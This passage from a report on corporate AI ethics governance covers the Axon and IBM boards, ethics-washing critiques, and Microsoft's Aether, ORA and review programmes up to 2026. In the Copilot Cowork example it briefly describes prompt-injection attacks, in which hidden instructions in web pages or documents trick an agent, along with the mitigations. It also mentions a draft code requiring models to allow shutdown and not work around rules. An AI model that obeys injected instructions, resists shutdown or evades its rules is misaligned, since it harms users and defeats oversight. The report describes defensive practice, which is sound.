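| Responsibilities | Reviews cases from business units and publishes positions on new technology | Advised on AI products in development and proposed ideas of its own |
| Legal structure | Part of the company | External advisory body |
| Membership | IBM executives and specialists | Eleven outsiders in 2019 and twelve by 2022; Axon chose the first, and members suggested later ones |
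| Decision-making | Can decide, under the oversight of senior leaders | Voted on advice that Axon could reject |
| Resources | Focal Points and a network of experts across the company | $5,000 a year for each member, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings; research help from the Policing Project |

According to Schuett and colleagues, managers can disband an internal board at will, while an external board can have a contract that requires the company to follow its decisions, but a company that broke the contract would face a financial penalty at worst. In 2023 they knew of only one board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram.

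Axon's board was external but had no such contract. It did overcome much of the difficulty outsiders have in getting information, because members signed limited confidentiality agreements and could put detailed questions to Axon's engineers. They had to keep unreleased products secret but could speak freely about a product once Axon made it public. After Axon announced the drones, the former members could therefore publish a report on ION without breaking those agreements.

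Schuett and colleagues also list ways to put pressure on a company without having legal power over it. A board can publish its decisions, its members can resign, and employees or shareholders can protest. Axon's board members published and resigned, and a shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that the company stop developing the drones. The resignations probably helped bring about the pause, but members can resign only once, so when Axon returned to face recognition, Friedman could criticise it only from outside.

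Smith argued against giving the board more power. He said that if it had governing rights over the company, Axon would have to add more members with "pro-public safety views", which would defeat the purpose of having it. He had a point, since the fight over ATEAC's membership might have been worse if that council could have blocked products. But Axon could have given its board a weaker power than a veto, such as the right to report before the company announced a weapon, which would have dealt with the main complaint of 2022.

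### Ethics washing and Bietti's reply

Critics of ethics washing would say that these design details miss the larger problem. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*, presents the charge and a response to it. Ben Green, who edited the issue, made three connected criticisms of ethics work in technology companies. First, its principles are too vague to guide decisions, and the bodies that apply them cannot veto projects. Second, it concentrates on how engineers should build a product and neglects whether the company should build it. Third, ethics staff end up looking for reforms that cost little because they work inside a business. Companies can then point to their ethics work when governments propose regulation.

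One of Green's examples is a European Commission expert group on AI that had only four ethicists among its 52 members. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who was responsible for drafting the group's "red lines" (uses of AI it would rule out), said that industry representatives had them removed.

Some ethics bodies could veto projects, so the claim that they cannot is too broad. Google's executives could stop a project, and its cloud committees turned down credit-scoring business. Axon's first board had no veto, but it helped keep face recognition off the company's cameras for six years. The charge of ethics washing fits Axon better after 2022. In his post on Edmonton, Smith argued that Axon should be the company to explore the technology because of its "strong ethics governance" and its record of pausing. He was using a refusal that the old board had recommended to support a trial that its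 former chair opposed.

In the same issue, Elettra Bietti of Harvard Law School accepted that ethics washing was a real problem but objected to "ethics bashing", Bietti's term for dismissing moral philosophy as company publicity or treating it as a rival to law and political action. People who want to regulate or ban a technology also rely on moral arguments, and philosophy can help them work out which of their reasons matter most.

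Bietti used surveillance as an example. One person may object that being watched makes people censor themselves, another that surveillance leads to discrimination, and a third that covert watching disrespects people. These objections lead to different policies, since someone concerned about discrimination might accept a system that reduced it, while someone concerned about respect might want a ban.

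Axon's first board based its 2019 advice mainly on the software's unreliability and unequal performance, and left the deeper question for later. That objection weakens as the software improves, which allowed Smith to present the Edmonton trial as consistent with the earlier refusal. An objection to scanning people's faces in public at all would have been harder to overcome with better software.

Bietti also concluded, however, that corporate ethics efforts were "by and large wrong", because companies tend to value ethics for the reputation or profit it brings. Defenders of Aether or IBM's board can use Bietti's argument against people who think ethics is worthless, but not as evidence that these committees work.

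### Ethics staff inside companies

Green drew heavily on an ethnography of the people responsible for ethics in Silicon Valley technology companies. It found that they felt pressure to connect ethical principles to sources of revenue. Showing that a company took ethics seriously could count for more than changing a product. At industry events, people routinely described ethics as self-regulation that would keep government regulation away.

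A senior researcher at one company said that an ethics process had to add value for product teams. If it was only a "massive roadblock", they would not follow it, "because they do not have to". Studies of this kind can show how the pressure works but not how common it is across the industry.

The researcher's remark suggests why it matters whether review is compulsory. Microsoft's product teams are less free to ignore ORA than they were to ignore Aether. IBM's Focal Points may be in a harder position because they work in the units whose projects they screen. IBM does not say who decides their pay or promotion.

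## Aether in the years of generative AI and its effect on other companies, 2020 to 2026

Once the Office of Responsible AI (ORA) was running the reviews, Aether increasingly advised on generative AI. Microsoft was investing heavily in OpenAI, the company that later launched ChatGPT, and wanted to put OpenAI's models into its products.

### The Laser studies

Aether organised what it called Laser studies of some of these models. For each study, experts from across Microsoft spend weeks or months examining what one emerging technology can do and how it might go wrong. They then recommend safeguards, further research and ways to keep reviewing the technology, and Aether shares the results with senior executives.

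Horvitz's page *Aether Committee* gives two examples. Experts studied pre-release versions of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In both cases Aether advised the product teams months before general release, when they still had time to make changes.

Horvitz's page calls the studies "influential" but does not identify any feature or release that a team changed or delayed because of them. The studies do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare the advice with the products. Aether could ask Microsoft's teams to put safeguards around GPT-4, but it probably had less say over the model itself because OpenAI built it.

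### The end of the ethics and society team

Microsoft also had an ethics and society team, separate from Aether and ORA. It worked within the company's AI organisation and helped designers and engineers apply the AI principles to their products. Microsoft eliminated the team in March 2023, as Platformer first reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

The team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and most of the others moved to jobs elsewhere in Microsoft. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team, during layoffs that affected 10,000 people across the company.

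Members of the ethics and society team said that, unlike ORA, they showed product teams how to apply ORA's principles and created rules in areas that had none. According to one former employee, people in product teams would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, that helped designers think about possible harms during product development. In its last months, the team was looking for risks in Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology.

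One of the team's last known pieces of work was a memo on Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions using OpenAI's DALL-E system. The team found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost impossible to distinguish from the artist's own work. It warned that this could harm artists and Microsoft's brand, and suggested blocking the names of living artists or creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work when someone searched for their name.

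Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes. The memo's emphasis on brand damage fits Green's criticism that ethics staff have to present their concerns in business terms.

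Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said its overall investment in responsible AI was increasing. It said that over six years it had added people in ORA and the product teams who were accountable for putting the principles into practice. This is a reasonable argument for closing a central team, because specialists who work on a product every day may notice problems sooner than people from another department. But they are also likely to answer to a manager who wants to release the product.

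Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting held after the October reorganisation. In it, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, told the team that chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider the reorganisation, Montgomery refused because "the pressures remain the same".

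The recording is better evidence about Microsoft's motives than either side's later statements. It is also awkward for the company's account of its own governance, because Scott helps lead the Responsible AI Council, the executive group that oversees the whole programme. Microsoft also had a lot of money at stake, having told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

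The cut left Aether and ORA in place. DeepLearning.AI's news item *Microsoft eliminates its ethics and society unit* noted that Microsoft had kept ORA and related teams that advised senior leadership, a description that fits Aether. Google made a similar change ten months later, when it split up its Responsible Innovation team.

### The system in 2026

By 2026 Microsoft had spread responsibility for AI across its management. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) and *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describe much the same structure.

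Champions in the product groups help colleagues follow the Responsible AI Standard. They work with division leads, who put new policies into practice. Each division has a corporate vice president who is accountable for following the rules and sits on the Responsible AI Council. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Scott lead the council, which meets every quarter. ORA still writes the policies and runs the Sensitive Uses review.

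The programme's leaders also report regularly to the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board of directors, so directors can in principle question Nadella and the other executives about AI risks. Microsoft does not describe any case where the committee or the council stopped a product.

This system gives ethics more reach than Aether had in 2018, when a group of experts and volunteers waited for employees to bring them difficult cases. A vice president who is personally accountable for a division's compliance has a reason to check it. But the same vice president usually also has sales or release targets, so how well the system works depends on what happens when compliance conflicts with those targets.

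In the year to mid-2026 Microsoft also rewrote the Standard, with help from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams. Some requirements now apply to every AI system, and others only in particular situations, such as extra rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. A new policy on "sensitive interactions" is meant to stop people from becoming emotionally entangled with chatbots. The Standard now also covers applications that Microsoft gets from other companies.

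The Standard prohibits deployments in certain "restricted" categories. Microsoft added to these categories to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring, and also updated its sales guidance and customer contracts. A ban under the Standard is firmer than anything Aether could impose, because reviewers do not have to persuade an executive each time, but the law already required these additions.

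Employees can also raise concerns under Microsoft's whistleblower policy. In 2026 the company reported that it had updated the policy to cover AI, but it did not say how many people had used it.

### What the review numbers show

Microsoft has had more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019 and processed over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. That is about 38 a month, compared with about 11 a month between July 2019 and January 2021. More than 30% of the latest year's cases involved agents or similar technology, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers.

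Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release that year. Some of them probably also went through a Sensitive Uses review, so adding the two figures could count the same product twice.

Employees answer a small set of factual questions about a product, and software directs them to the requirements for its level of risk. This makes it practical to review almost everything, whereas staff could not have debated nearly 50 products a week the way Aether's working group debated face recognition for the police. The result depends heavily on those first answers, though Microsoft has added quality checks to catch products put in the wrong category.

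Microsoft does not say in the 2026 report how many refusals there were, or how many teams withdrew a proposal or had to accept conditions. "Reviewed" and "processed" could describe a product that passed unchanged, one that reviewers altered substantially, or one that Microsoft abandoned.

The published examples show reviewers adding safeguards. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went through a Sensitive Uses review because it can act on a user's behalf. Reviewers worried that someone could hide instructions in a web page or document and trick the agent into following them. The product team tested how well the agent resisted such attacks and limited it to files and services the user could already reach. The agent also must ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission.

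Reviewers of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, were concerned about unreliable sources and users who leave out important details. The team made it draw on established medical sources and ask follow-up questions. Microsoft then opened it to a limited group of American adults in May 2026.

Microsoft gave a similar example in 2025 with Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The reviewers' main concern was that the draft might not match the findings. To meet their requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and made radiologists approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. By the end of the public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts without changes.

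These are genuine limits on actual products, and the Sensitive Uses team can impose requirements beyond the Standard. But Microsoft chose the examples, and all three products were released. Google at least described the credit-scoring products it had turned down.

### Aether's place and the draft code of conduct

In its 2025 report Microsoft listed Aether among several teams with "critical functions" in finding, measuring and managing AI risks. The others were Microsoft Research, the engineers who build responsible AI tools, and the AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses. A footnote described Aether's committee and working groups as a source of scientific and engineering expertise. Microsoft did not mention Aether in its 2026 report.

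This is weak evidence that Aether has ended. Companies do not name every committee in their annual reports, and Aether's members may have been among the researchers who helped rewrite the Standard. But Aether was clearly not central to how Microsoft wanted to present its programme in 2026.

ORA has also begun doing work similar to Aether's. Its Emerging Technologies programme, which Microsoft dates to 2025, studies new capabilities such as chatbot memory and agents that operate a computer. It gives product teams early guidance on risks that formal policy does not yet cover. The role of advising on new technology may be moving from Aether to ORA, as the Sensitive Uses review did, though Microsoft has not said so.

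A different part of the company, Microsoft AI, wrote the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman leads the division, which develops the company's own MAI models. He called the draft a constitution of sorts for future models in a Reuters interview that appeared in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027.

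The code covers how models should behave, whereas the Standard sets requirements for the people who build and deploy them. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model would have to allow itself to be shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

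It is unclear whether Aether or ORA helped write the draft. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) presented it as a public consultation, so outsiders can comment on it, which they could never do with Aether's advice. But the division that builds the models is also writing the rules for them and can decide which comments to accept.

### The Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft, prompted by press reports rather than an internal review, cut off some services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence. In August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Some current and former employees had already been protesting against the company's work with the Israeli military for more than a year.

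Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September Smith announced that the inquiry had found evidence to support parts of The Guardian's report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services. The company's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

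Microsoft turned to outside lawyers when the stakes were high and the accusations were public. Neither ORA nor Aether had a known role in the inquiry, though either may have advised Smith privately.

The Sensitive Uses review might not have caught the problem even if everyone had followed the rules. Mass surveillance plainly falls under its human rights criterion, but the review covers AI systems that Microsoft develops or deploys, and it normally starts when an employee reports a project, so a customer who rents storage may never trigger it. Microsoft also promises not to look at customers' data, and the investigators relied on the company's business records. The journalists, by contrast, had sources who knew what was in the recordings.

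Microsoft gave up some business in this case, so its stated limits had some effect. But Microsoft enforced them only after public exposure, which makes the case better evidence for the value of a free press than of internal review.

### What other companies took from Aether

Aether's clearest effect outside Microsoft is technical. In 2019 it started a project on media provenance, which means showing where a picture or recording came from and whether anyone has altered it. That work led Microsoft to found Project Origin with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the New York Times. Microsoft later helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard attaches a verifiable record of origin to a file.

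According to *Aether Committee*, C2PA includes over 100 companies and supports a network of more than 2,000 organisations, among them camera makers and media producers. This is Horvitz's account of his own committee, but it names the project, the partners and the resulting standard, so it is much easier to check than the claim about lost sales. C2PA combined Aether's work with a similar initiative that Adobe had started in 2019.

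C2PA is also a limited kind of influence. A company can label its AI-generated images without letting an ethics committee delay or refuse anything.

The evidence that others copied Microsoft's governance is much weaker. Microsoft published its Standard in 2022, so any company can borrow from it. In 2026 it reported that its training and knowledge-sharing programmes had reached more than 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers in a year. Its methods could plausibly spread in these ways, but it is hard to find a company or lawmaker that credits the Standard or the Sensitive Uses criteria as a source for its own rules.

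Microsoft makes the more specific claim that it was a key contributor to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Many organisations contribute to such standards, though, and Microsoft does not say which parts came from its own rules or whether Aether was involved.

Governments also influenced Microsoft. Microsoft organises its risk management around four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) taken from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It changed its list of restricted uses because of European law.

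The AI Act's category of "high-risk" systems looks a lot like the Sensitive Uses criteria, but European lawmakers could have arrived at a similar list without reading Microsoft's. Both lists cover AI that affects people's access to work or credit, or their treatment by the police. Discrimination law and human rights treaties had dealt with these subjects for decades, and Microsoft itself traces its approach to United Nations documents on human rights.

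The origin of pairing an expert committee with a permanent office is also hard to trace. Google had described a similar arrangement by December 2018, which by most accounts was before Microsoft's ORA existed, and IBM's board is older than Microsoft's Champions programme, which began in 2020. Microsoft, Google and IBM may simply have adapted the similar arrangements that large companies already had for privacy and security.
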